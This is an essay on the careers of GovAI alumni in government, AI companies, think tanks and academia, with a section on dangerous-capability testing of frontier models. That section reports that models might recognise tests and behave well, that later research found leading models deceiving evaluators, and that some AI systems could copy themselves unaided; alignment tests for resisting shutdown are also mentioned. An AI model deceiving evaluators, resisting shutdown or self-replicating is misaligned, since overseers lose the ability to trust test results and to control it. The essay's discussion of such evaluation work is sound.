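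People from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded in 2019, reached higher posts and reached them earlier. Its first director, Jason Matheny, left in 2021 for a senior position on technology and national security in Joe Biden's White House. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan also left CSET for the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates American foreign and defence policy. Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, became the White House's special adviser on AI. Matheny and Chhabra were in government nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

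Open Philanthropy had warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left, but it gave CSET another large grant a few months after he did. A funder that hopes its grantees will advise governments should expect some of the best ones to join government, so Matheny's departure was arguably a success for the original grant.

CSET's advantage probably owes a lot to its founding team of former officials. Its early recruits had less to learn about government, and its office was a short drive from the White House. American national security posts also generally require citizenship and a security clearance, which would exclude many of the people who trained with GovAI in Oxford but fewer of CSET's recruits.

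It is unclear from this comparison which organisation was the better investment. CSET had received far more of Open Philanthropy's money than GovAI, so it would be expected to have placed more people. Some of them might also have reached the White House without CSET. Chhabra, for instance, had already worked on the National Security Council under Barack Obama.

Senior White House posts also tend to be short, because appointees normally leave when the other party wins the presidency. Biden's had to go by January 2025, but Leung kept her job in AISI when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. Career posts in an American agency or on a congressional committee can also outlast a president, so the less glamorous jobs that GovAI's alumni take may have some advantages.

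GovAI's Washington fellowship may eventually lead more people into these careers, but its first fellows began in autumn 2025, so few are likely to have reached a senior post yet.

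## Alumni in the policy and safety teams of AI companies

AI companies began hiring people connected to GovAI years before governments did. Miles Brundage, an FHI researcher and GovAI affiliate, joined OpenAI in 2018. Cullen O'Keefe, a GovAI intern in the summer of 2018, joined OpenAI's policy team in August 2019, soon after finishing law school, according to his post *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (2020). The biggest move came in 2021, when Dafoe left Oxford for DeepMind.

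### Dafoe at Google DeepMind

Dafoe was already informally advising DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he could do more from inside the company, where he would understand the decisions they faced and could advise other senior people too. He thinks the outcome of a crisis often depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. In 2020 he had argued much the same about governments and nuclear weapons.

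He also took the job to strengthen leaders whose character he trusted, and he judged Hassabis and Legg to be wise and serious about safety. This reason is bolder because it means helping a particular company succeed.

Dafoe was at one point both DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance and president of GovAI, according to *Allan Dafoe*, a profile from IGCC, a University of California institute. By July 2024 he was DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. A biography from that month in his *Select Recorded Talks* says he oversaw policy, tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and plans for reducing risks. GovAI now gives his title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, without the word "safety", though this doesn't prove that his duties changed.

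"Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini. Part of Dafoe's team tries to forecast when these models will acquire dangerous abilities, studies how to test for them, and works out how the company should respond. This work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind published in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could help cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Researchers regularly test how close models are to these levels. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reports that the framework also describes what researchers should do if a model reaches one.

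The test results inform decisions about release. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, the results show where safeguards are most urgent, for example where a model should refuse to answer.

Some other members of Dafoe's team work with Google's policy department to advise on laws, norms and institutions. Others try to anticipate problems that more powerful AI may bring. Dafoe described the team as "quite small" and dependent on DeepMind's technical safety, responsibility and policy teams. Much of its work therefore consists of advising decision-makers.

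Dealing with governments is partly public relations. Google DeepMind has advertised for someone to lead its public affairs work on frontier AI, present its safety approach to officials and "grow mindshare and influence in key markets". The advertisement does not place the job in Dafoe's team, but it lists safety frameworks among the subjects for campaigns, so a framework that Dafoe's team helped create to limit risk is also useful to Google's lobbyists.

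### Who else moved, and when

Toby Shevlane, who had written papers with Dafoe at Oxford, also went to DeepMind. He spent two and a half years there before starting a forecasting company, according to his biography on Founder Lodge's *Mantic*. The company was announced in August 2025, so he must have joined DeepMind by about February 2023.

Joslyn Barnhart was a professor of international relations who had written a book on humiliation and status in world politics. GovAI's profile, *Joslyn Barnhart*, lists her as its Applied Research Lead. She now works on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, also titled *Joslyn Barnhart*. Neither profile says when she moved. GovAI may have helped her switch to AI, but she already had an academic career.

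Anne le Roux, who helped set up GovAI as an independent organisation, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. This is a senior management job that does not necessarily involve safety or policy.

For most later moves, GovAI names only the employers. They include the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI companies set up in 2023 to work together on safety.

| Name | Connection to GovAI | Employer | When they joined |
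|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Affiliate, formerly at FHI | OpenAI | 2018 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Intern, then affiliate | OpenAI | August 2019 |
| Allan Dafoe | Founder | DeepMind | 2021 |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder | OpenAI | 2021 |
| Toby Shevlane | Researcher | DeepMind | By about February 2023 |
| Anne le Roux | Staff | Anthropic | Early 2023 |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Applied Research Lead | Google DeepMind | Not stated |
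| Claire Dennis | Research Scholar | Microsoft | Not stated |
| Not named | Seasonal Fellows | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | By early 2024 |
| Not named | Seasonal Fellows, 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum | After the fellowship |
| Not named | Research Scholars | Google DeepMind | 2024 |
| Not named | Seasonal Fellows, 2025 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum | After the fellowship |
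| Not named | Research Scholars | Microsoft | 2025 |

The table may count Dennis twice, since Dennis could also be the scholar who went to Microsoft in 2025. It also includes Brundage, an affiliate rather than an alumnus, whom Dafoe named among the people who had passed through GovAI. GovAI does not separate the two groups when it tells applicants that its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

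Google DeepMind appears in four of the five groups of unnamed graduates. Dafoe's presence there may have helped graduates get jobs, but the company also has its headquarters in London, where many fellows would like to stay. GovAI has not said how many graduates Google DeepMind has hired.

The early recruits had more room to shape their jobs. When Brundage and O'Keefe joined OpenAI, few companies had a settled way of deciding whether a language model was safe to release. A fellow who joins in 2026 enters a large company with an established safety framework and probably has several managers between them and the chief executive. That fellow may do excellent work and still have far less influence than Dafoe.

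### Testing models for extreme risks

Shevlane's Oxford doctorate was about how AI researchers should share their work, and covered OpenAI's decisions about releasing its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anyone making such a decision needs to know what harm the model could do, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to find out. DeepMind publicised the paper that May in Shevlane's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023).

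Of its 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and the rest at universities and non-profits. Five worked or had worked at GovAI: Shevlane, Dafoe, Leung, Garfinkel and Anderljung. Leung and le Roux had helped organise a workshop on the subject in February 2023.

The paper defines an extreme risk by its scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. It recommends two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could do such harm, for instance by finding weaknesses in computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether it would tend to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting attempts to shut it down. It says developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause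 extreme harm, were someone to misuse it or the model itself to go wrong.

The proposed procedure starts before the company trains its new model:

1. Researchers test smaller or older models and try to predict what the new one will be able to do.
2. They repeat the tests during training. If the results are worrying, the company delays or pauses training while they find the cause, and then changes its methods or trains a weaker model.
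3. Before release, the company's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors examine the model.
4. The company releases it gradually, watches how people use it, and restricts or withdraws it if necessary.

Shevlane and colleagues thought a company might need to run these tests even before letting its own engineers use a model to write code. They also suggested that an outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs.

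ARC Evals, a team at a non-profit research group, had already done this kind of testing on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. The paper added a detailed account of how test results should affect a company's decisions, and employees of three competing companies supported it. Shevlane was also at DeepMind by then, so he was developing an academic interest inside a company more than bringing it a finished idea from a university.

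DeepMind soon used the tests. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, cites the paper and describes tests of hacking, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation (roughly, getting resources and spreading without human help), and awareness of the model's own surroundings. The models could solve some beginner-level hacking problems but struggled when they had to explore and plan for longer. They were not close to succeeding at most of the self-proliferation tasks.

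The 2024 framework then linked tests to thresholds. By mid-2025, Google was testing whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and AI research, and whether it could behave deceptively. The model reached none of the critical levels, although its best attempts at two AI research tasks beat the best solutions by human experts. Its hacking ability had risen enough that the company began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards.

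Other developers adopted similar practices. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, dangerous capability evaluations have become central to understanding catastrophic risk from AI. It cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a framework from the evaluation group METR as ways to decide when such a risk is unacceptable. Both date from 2023, so several groups were working on the problem at the same time, and Shevlane's paper deserves only part of the credit.

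The testing also has limits. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model might behave well because it recognised a test, and that people might trust the results too much. *ANCHOR* reports that later research has found leading models can deceive their evaluators, and it criticises the main tests for examining single abilities in situations designed by researchers. On the dangers themselves, it cites studies in which 11 of 32 AI systems could already copy themselves without human help.

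Companies have adopted internal testing more readily than outside control. In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google measured its model against levels it had set itself. This is better than releasing a model untested, but much weaker than requiring an auditor's permission to release it.

### Why some of them left

O'Keefe left OpenAI in April 2024, apparently by resigning, according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*. He had worked there for four and a half years in various legal and policy jobs, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*. He wrote that he was still pursuing safe and beneficial AI, "but now in an independent role". The statement included no detailed complaint, so it would be unfair to present his departure as a protest.

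When Brundage left that October, he gave three main reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased, and he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He accepted that a company can reasonably restrict what its staff publish, and had helped to write OpenAI's rules, but for him the constraints had "become too much". He was also sure that working there had biased his analysis to some extent.

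He thought most people offered a job at OpenAI could do a lot of good there, especially in safety and security. But he argued that outsiders were often better placed to do policy research, because people are right to be suspicious of policy recommendations from a company with money at stake.

Brundage and O'Keefe have since worked on the outside checks that the 2023 paper recommended. Brundage runs an institute that aims to make independent auditing of leading AI companies effective and universal, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*. O'Keefe co-wrote a paper on such audits in 2026 and is now managing director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, according to LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*. Their years inside a company may help, since auditors need to know where a company keeps its evidence and which questions it may avoid answering.

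After Shevlane left DeepMind, he and Ben Day, a machine-learning researcher, raised $4 million for Mantic, which uses AI to predict world events, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Neither Tech.eu nor his short biography gives a reason for his leaving. The 2023 paper mentioned high scores in forecasting contests on world affairs as a possible sign of dangerous political skill. A good forecaster is a long way from being able to seize power, but Mantic shows that an ability on a safety researcher's list can also become a product, since forecasting is valuable to governments and businesses.

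### What companies get from hiring critics

Hiring a respected safety researcher can make a company look responsible while making it harder for that researcher to criticise it. Brundage's complaints about publishing support the second concern, as does the case of Helen Toner, who has served on the boards of both OpenAI and GovAI. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attacked her for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was a director with a duty to oversee Altman, so a junior employee could reasonably expect even less tolerance.

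Brundage found that people often dismissed urgent warnings about AI as hype when they came from the industry. A company can therefore gain a reputation for caution by employing someone like him, while he becomes less believable to the public. He could speak more freely after he left OpenAI, and he immediately said that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready for AI with broadly human-level abilities. Outsiders can't tell what the people who stay would have written if they had left.

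Safety staff may also help a company move faster. If better tests halve the chance that any one release causes a disaster, but give managers enough confidence to release twice as many models, the expected number of disasters stays the same. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that a company might learn from a rival's test results that it was falling behind and cut corners to catch up.

Helping DeepMind was part of Dafoe's aim. If Hassabis and Legg are more careful than their competitors, a stronger DeepMind could make the world safer. But Dafoe's own research gives a reason to doubt this. He told 80,000 Hours that when one group gains an advantage from a technology, military and economic competition eventually forces others to adopt it or fall behind. Careful leaders may face the same pressure and make much the same choices as careless ones. Dafoe reconciles these ideas by arguing that individuals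 matter most at critical moments. This is plausible, but it gives an insider little reason to leave before such a moment arrives.

The best reply to the worry about capture is that if people who worry about extreme risks refused policy and safety jobs at AI companies, the companies would still fill them, perhaps with people who worried less. Companies write their own safety rules, which means deciding what counts as a dangerous result and how much testing is enough. The law left many of the important choices to them when Brundage was at OpenAI. Shevlane and colleagues argued that outside testing cannot replace internal testing, because employees know how a model works and have fuller access to it.

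This reply is stronger for testing than for policy advice. Testers need access that outsiders rarely get, whereas a lawyer can analyse a proposed regulation well from a university or think tank. Brundage made roughly this distinction, although he thought OpenAI still needed some people inside to argue for good policies.

### Whether safety staff have overruled commercial wishes

The clearest evidence would be a case in which managers wanted to release a model and safety staff stopped them. The two Gemini reports and Brundage's account describe no such case. When Google DeepMind announced its framework in 2024, it said the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models", so the promise constrained it little at the time. The company did change its work in response to Gemini 2.5's hacking ability, but the model had not reached the critical level, and Google did not have to choose between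 following its framework and launching the model.

Brundage says his teams at OpenAI started its programme of inviting outsiders to look for flaws in models and drove its first few system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. These practices gave outsiders more information and probably led to some fixes before release, though he does not claim that they gave his teams a veto.

OpenAI's safety teams seem to have been in a weak position. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team on controlling future AI, resigned and urged his former colleagues to change the company's culture. Fortune (2024) cited a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was moving its work into other research groups. When Brundage left five months later, the company also split up his team, which advised on readiness for advanced AI. Neither man was a GovAI alumnus, and a team's work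 can continue after a reorganisation, but managers who can break up a safety team have considerable power over anyone who hopes to overrule them.

Some successful objections may never become public. A company might delay a model after a private warning and blame the delay on engineering, particularly if explaining the danger would help someone exploit it. On the other hand, companies like to advertise their caution, and they could do so persuasively by announcing that safety staff had stopped a launch.

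OpenAI's board had far more formal power than any policy adviser. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, and he was back within days.

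## Alumni in think tanks, universities and organisations they founded

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, helped to found CSET, a think tank at Georgetown. According to CSET, she has been its interim executive director since September 2025. Earlier that year she testified to a House subcommittee on how trade secrets protect American AI development. She also sits on GovAI's board, but that doesn't make her an alumna, so her career shouldn't be credited to GovAI's training.

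Many people who trained at GovAI have gone to think tanks, where they choose policy questions, write reports and explain them to officials, much as they did as fellows. GovAI names seven think tanks where its alumni have worked, including CSET, the Heritage Foundation and the Tony Blair Institute. Heritage is firmly conservative, while a former Labour prime minister set up the Tony Blair Institute. This is some evidence against the worry that GovAI's recruits all think alike, although the list could represent only one alumnus at each think tank.

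### Posts at think tanks

The table separates alumni from affiliates, whose careers GovAI may have done little to shape. RAND is a large American research organisation that does a lot of work for the armed forces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, and the Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington.

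| Organisation | Person | Link to GovAI | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Lennart Heim | Fellow, Research Scholar, then staff | Leads research on computing power |
| RAND Europe | Eric Drexler | Affiliate | Senior Research Fellow |
| Institute for Law & AI | Cullen O'Keefe | Intern, then affiliate | Research director |
| Institute for Law & AI | Not named | Seasonal Fellows, 2025 | Not stated |
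| IAPS | Jamie Bernardi, Hamish Low, Oliver Ritchie, Lara Thurnherr | Former fellows or researchers | Temporary fellowships, 2024 and 2025 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Hamish Hobbs | Affiliate | Director of AI Policy |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Jess Whittlestone | Affiliate | Senior Adviser on AI Policy |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Not named | Research Scholars, 2025 | Not stated |
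| Foundation for American Innovation | Not named | Seasonal Fellows, 2025 | Not stated |
| Center for Technology and Statecraft | Amelia Michael | Research Scholar, 2025 | Research Fellow, robotics policy |
| Tony Blair Institute | Elizabeth Seger | Research Scholar | Senior Policy Advisor |

Only four of the people named, Heim, O'Keefe, Michael and Seger, are alumni with posts more lasting than a fellowship. The posts at IAPS were further training, and both people named at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are affiliates. GovAI is also only one of several sources of staff for these organisations. The ERA Fellowship lists two of its alumni at RAND and two at the Institute for Law & AI.

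### Lennart Heim and computing power

Heim is probably the best example of a specialist whom GovAI trained and another institution then hired. According to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*, he led GovAI's work on compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs. The idea is that AI has improved largely because developers have trained it with more and more computing power, so a government that can see or restrict large amounts of computing power has some control over who builds the most advanced systems.

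Lennart Heim's papers, listed on his GovAI page, explore how computing power might be used to govern AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* looks at the companies that rent out computing power, which could, for example, protect AI systems from theft or attack and keep records that help policymakers see what developers are doing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* deals with a weakness in the approach. As chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computing power, training a model with a given ability costs less, and more developers can afford it. A rule that works well for a handful of companies may therefore become harder to enforce within a few years.

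Heim continued working on the subject at RAND, where he leads compute research in the Technology and Security Policy Center and is a professor at RAND's graduate school, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*. The Org's *Lennart Heim* dates his leadership role from April 2024 and also mentions earlier work at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. GovAI therefore doesn't account for all of his expertise, but he held posts there while he was becoming known for it.

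He remains an adjunct fellow of GovAI. Its list of 2025 publications includes a paper he co-wrote on trends in AI supercomputers, though by then he had been at RAND for months. Anyone comparing the two institutions' output could easily count the paper twice.

### Remco Zwetsloot and the Horizon Institute

Remco Zwetsloot, who compiled the early reading list for newcomers, was a research affiliate and doctoral scholar at GovAI in its Oxford years, according to CSET's *Remco Zwetsloot*. He joined the team that launched CSET and studied where America's AI experts come from. He publicised the finding that more than 80% of international students who earned American doctorates in AI stayed in the country for at least five years. In October 2021 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington announced that it was hiring him to continue this work (CSIS, 2021).

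His next project came out of a problem he had noticed while recruiting for CSET in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting people who understood the technology very well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people, but there were few programmes he could send them to, so in 2022 he co-founded one, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

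Horizon's fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to government offices and think tanks that might take them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full-time for one or two years. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or a federal agency. The work does not always concern AI. One early fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

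GovAI's fellows finish with a piece of research and usually still have to find a job, whereas Horizon's fellows are already working in one. Horizon's approach gets around slow government hiring and tight budgets. But hosts risk little by accepting a fellow they don't have to pay, so whether anyone employs the fellow afterwards is a better test of success than the placement itself.

Horizon seems to do well on that test. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, found in its undated evaluation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that Horizon had placed everyone it had tried to place, more than 50 people. All those who had finished were still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors and had interviewed only some of the fellows, and it said it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. Horizon later said in a job advertisement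 on Mediabistro that it had placed more than 100 people through the fellowship, and in another on Rise that over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time roles.

In 2023, most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows received $70,000. Zwetsloot did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. By July 2026 these salaries had risen to $130,000 and $78,000, with $190,000 or more for senior fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The senior rate makes it harder to avoid attracting people who would refuse government pay, although some experienced engineers would still take a large pay cut to become fellows.

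Horizon also runs a part-time online programme for people who don't need a placement. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) says it suits people such as mid-career professionals who need money and contacts for three to 12 months while they change fields, and professors who want a link with a Washington organisation.

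Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its first class. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this in a single grant in 2023, nearly four times what it gave GovAI that May. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mostly pass on money from donors they don't have to name. Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore have given more than the 39% on record. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and refuses donations meant to bring about particular policies, but this has not satisfied all its critics.

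Horizon is the most substantial organisation that anyone from the early GovAI circle has founded to train others, but it is only loosely connected to GovAI's work. In the Chronicle's edited interview, Zwetsloot says he went from his doctorate to OpenAI for a few months and then to CSET, and he doesn't mention GovAI. He got the idea for Horizon at CSET and the starting money from Open Philanthropy. Horizon is better evidence for funding several related groups than for funding GovAI in particular, since people may combine what they learned at each group.

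Zwetsloot himself thinks fellowships are too small to solve the government's shortage of experts, and that it needs permanent expertise of its own.

### Research bodies connected to GovAI

Dafoe also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and one another. He is still a trustee, according to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The foundation's research director, Lewis Hammond, is a GovAI affiliate and a doctoral candidate at Oxford. He was the lead author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, whose 44 authors include Alan Chan of GovAI.

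The foundation is trying to build a field of research, so the number of people it has placed in jobs is a poor measure of its success. GovAI's founder is using the same approach there on a narrower subject. Others in GovAI's network have also started organisations. Brian Tse, an affiliate, founded Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative continues AI governance research at the university GovAI left, with help from $5.4 million granted by Open Philanthropy. Its visiting fellows include Dafoe and Andrew Sutton, a GovAI affiliate who studies what AI governance means for the financial system. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the initiative, was on GovAI's board when it published its report for 2025, but GovAI no longer lists him as a director. The initiative also takes trainees from elsewhere, including a 2025 IAPS fellow placed there to study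 how authoritarian governments might use AI.

### What became of the academic subject

GovAI began as a professor's research group, and in 2018 one could reasonably have expected its field to grow as academic subjects usually do, through professorships, journals and doctoral students. To some extent it has. Jeffrey Ding, who worked with Dafoe at Oxford on what makes an asset strategic, is now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University and a member of GovAI's board. Baobao Zhang, an affiliate, is an associate professor of political science at Syracuse University. She still works with GovAI's researchers, and in 2025 they published a study of what local American officials thought about AI in 2022 and 2023. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another affiliate, is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where she works across philosophy and software.

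Some alumni study AI governance from university posts in older disciplines. The university pays their salaries, and they can train doctoral students for decades without asking a foundation to renew a grant. But colleagues in political science or philosophy will judge them for promotion, and may not care whether a paper helped a regulator.

Publishing follows a similar pattern. GovAI highlights its papers in the journal *Science* and at the computing conferences FAccT and NeurIPS, none of which is specifically for AI governance. Researchers evidently still get more prestige from established outlets than from any journal dedicated to their field.

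Leung, Garfinkel and Shevlane, all from GovAI's early circle, earned doctorates but went on to work outside universities. According to ERA's *2024 Mentors*, Chan was finishing a doctorate in Canada while he was a Research Scholar. He is now on GovAI's staff. Established academics have also left universities. Dafoe and Joslyn Barnhart were both professors before they joined Google DeepMind. According to GovAI, Michael Bennett worked in political philosophy for ten years and was lecturing at Nottingham Trent University before he moved into AI governance. Valerie Belu, who directs GovAI's training, used to teach politics at Oxford. Heim became a professor, but at a think tank's graduate school.

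GovAI says its alumni have held "roles" at universities including Yale, Harvard and Cambridge, but doesn't say how many or whether they were professors or students. Graduate study is one of the most common paths for fellows without a long-term job in the field after a year, so many of these alumni may be students. Some could become professors in the 2030s. The known careers suggest that, so far, more people have moved from universities to AI governance organisations than in the other direction.

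One account of GovAI's departure from Oxford in 2021 is that the university failed to hold on to a promising subject. It made Dafoe choose between Oxford and DeepMind while FHI's hiring was frozen, and it lost both him and the centre. GovAI, which had called itself an academic centre, now calls itself a think tank. It can't award degrees, so a student who wants to write a thesis with one of its researchers also needs a university.

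The other explanation is that GovAI left because it had outgrown the university. Most of its members already worked elsewhere, and independence let it hire and train people much faster. In the time GovAI grew from nine core researchers to 40 staff, a conventional department might have appointed only two lecturers. Academic work on AI governance continued after GovAI left. Oxford got a new research group on the subject, and Ó hÉigeartaigh runs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge.

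The second account better explains GovAI's growth, while the first explains what the field lost. Officials who wanted advice in 2023 needed it within weeks, and academic journals are rarely that quick. But a tenured professor can tell a funder that its favourite policy is a mistake without endangering her salary. Someone on a one-year post at a think tank that depends on the same funder has more reason to be careful. Philanthropists who were unsure which policies would do good would have benefited from a few more people with a professor's job security.

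### The same people in several places

Bernardi's career shows how closely connected these organisations are. He co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and ran its AI safety course, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*. BlueDot existed before he came to GovAI, so it does not count as an organisation founded by GovAI's alumni. He then became a GovAI fellow in early 2024 and an IAPS fellow later that year, and he also mentored for ERA. Nicole Wong, who now helps to run GovAI's fellowships, was previously a fellow at another programme, Pivotal, according to GovAI's *Nicole Wong*.

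The organisations are connected at more senior levels too. Michael Aird, a GovAI affiliate, directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's donors. Sam Manning, a GovAI researcher, wrote a 2025 paper for the Foundation for American Innovation on how the Department of Labor could track AI's effects on jobs. The foundation has taken on GovAI graduates and Horizon fellows. Heim, by then at RAND, wrote a paper with Manning and others at GovAI on how countries might share the benefits of AI.

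In a young field, such contacts help researchers quickly find an expert on chips or Chinese policy, and let a think tank ask someone it trusts about a job applicant. They also make it harder to get an independent opinion. An official who doubted a GovAI report on chips might turn to CSET, whose director sits on GovAI's board, or to RAND, where a GovAI adjunct fellow leads the research on the subject. Both might well disagree with GovAI, but if they agreed, that would be weaker evidence than agreement from organisations with no ties to it.

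## How much of these careers GovAI caused

GovAI says that about 60% of its fellowship alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. That is a respectable result for a three-month programme, but to measure the programme's counterfactual effect, we would also need to know where the same people would have ended up without it. The only estimates of that effect that GovAI has published come from the alumni themselves.

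### What GovAI has measured

GovAI doesn't say how many alumni the 60% is based on, which cohorts it covers or what counts as "longer-term". It published the figure in early 2026, before any of the 2025 fellows had been out of the program for a year, so the figure must describe earlier, smaller cohorts. The largest of those had 36 people. If GovAI counted only that cohort, 60% would be about 22 people, and the rate would change by more than five points if two fellows had chosen different careers. The fellowship has since grown to 81 people a year, and the job market may not absorb that many as easily as it did 36.

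The figure is strict in one respect, because it doesn't count a graduate who starts a doctorate on AI regulation as placed. It presumably also excludes someone on a six-month contract in a ministry. Either could end up with more influence than a colleague in a permanent job at a think tank.

In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, the vast majority of respondents credited the fellowship with speeding up their careers and significantly increasing their future impact. On average, they estimated that it had brought their careers forward by a year and raised their impact by 50%. GovAI did not publish the number of respondents, the response rate or the wording of the questions.

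In a small group, one person can greatly raise the average. If nine people each reported a 10% increase in impact and a tenth reported 410%, the average would be 50%, although the fellowship had made little difference to nine of them. The question is also very hard to answer, because former fellows have to imagine the career they would otherwise have had, guess how much good it would have done, and compare that with a career that has barely started. If the early funders were right that it is uncertain whether a policy does good or harm, it is also uncertain whether 50% more impact is a good thing.

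The estimate of a year's acceleration is easier to interpret, and it is modest. People who think GovAI sped up their careers by a year apparently expect that they would have reached the same point a year later without it. If that is typical, GovAI mainly affected when people entered the field and had much less effect on whether they entered it.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to technical AI safety with experienced researchers, published the response rate for its own alumni survey in 2024. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, and 78% of them were working on AI alignment, some independently. If none of the other alumni were, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them were, it would be about 90%. GovAI has not published enough about its survey for outsiders to calculate the same range.

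MATS also reported how some answers were distributed. For example, 10% of alumni said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. This is more useful than an average, though it still depends on alumni's guesses about how MATS affected them.

### An outside count of fellows

The largest outside dataset comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 118 from GovAI. Clay found them through LinkedIn, so the dataset includes only people who mentioned their fellowship there, and he estimated that it covered between a third and a half of all alumni. Coverage of GovAI may be better than average, since the cohorts GovAI has reported from 2019 to 2025, excluding 2021, total only about 165 people.

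Of the 118 GovAI alumni, 24 (20.3%) had done at least one other fellowship, close to the 21.5% for the whole dataset. Fifteen had done one before GovAI and 12 did one afterwards, so at least three did both. Those 12 are 10.2% of GovAI's alumni, compared with 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA. Clay was surprised that so many people did another fellowship after one that should have led directly to a job, and thought it didn't seem very efficient. One reader replied that some people need six months of support, rather than three, to change careers.

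GovAI had especially strong links with other governance programmes. Clay counted 13 direct moves between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos, another governance fellowship. The nine moves between GovAI and IAPS are hard to reconcile with the dataset, which lists only 12 people under IAPS, only four of whom had done any other fellowship. The exact counts are therefore doubtful, though the links are probably real.

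Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni across all nine programmes were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. This figure isn't comparable with GovAI's 60%, which covers only longer-term governance roles. It is also much less reliable, because Clay extracted the data with AI tools and judged for himself who counted as working in the field. When a reader asked for his definition in the discussion of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he said he had none and was "eyeballing it a bit".

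Another reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni, while Clay had found 218. Some of the missing people may have left the field and dropped MATS from their profiles because a new employer wouldn't recognise it. Others may have become senior and removed it to avoid unwanted messages. The reader thought the first explanation more likely, which would make the 80% too high.

A third reader asked how many fellows had joined the companies building the most advanced AI, and in what roles. Clay's rough answer was 4.5%, or about 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. Some of them may be making AI more powerful, which many funders of these programmes would see as a harm. They would still count as successes in a placement rate if the field were defined loosely enough.

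Clay called the counterfactual effect "The Golden Egg" and asked for help working out how to measure it. He did not claim his data could do so.

### Why a high placement rate proves little

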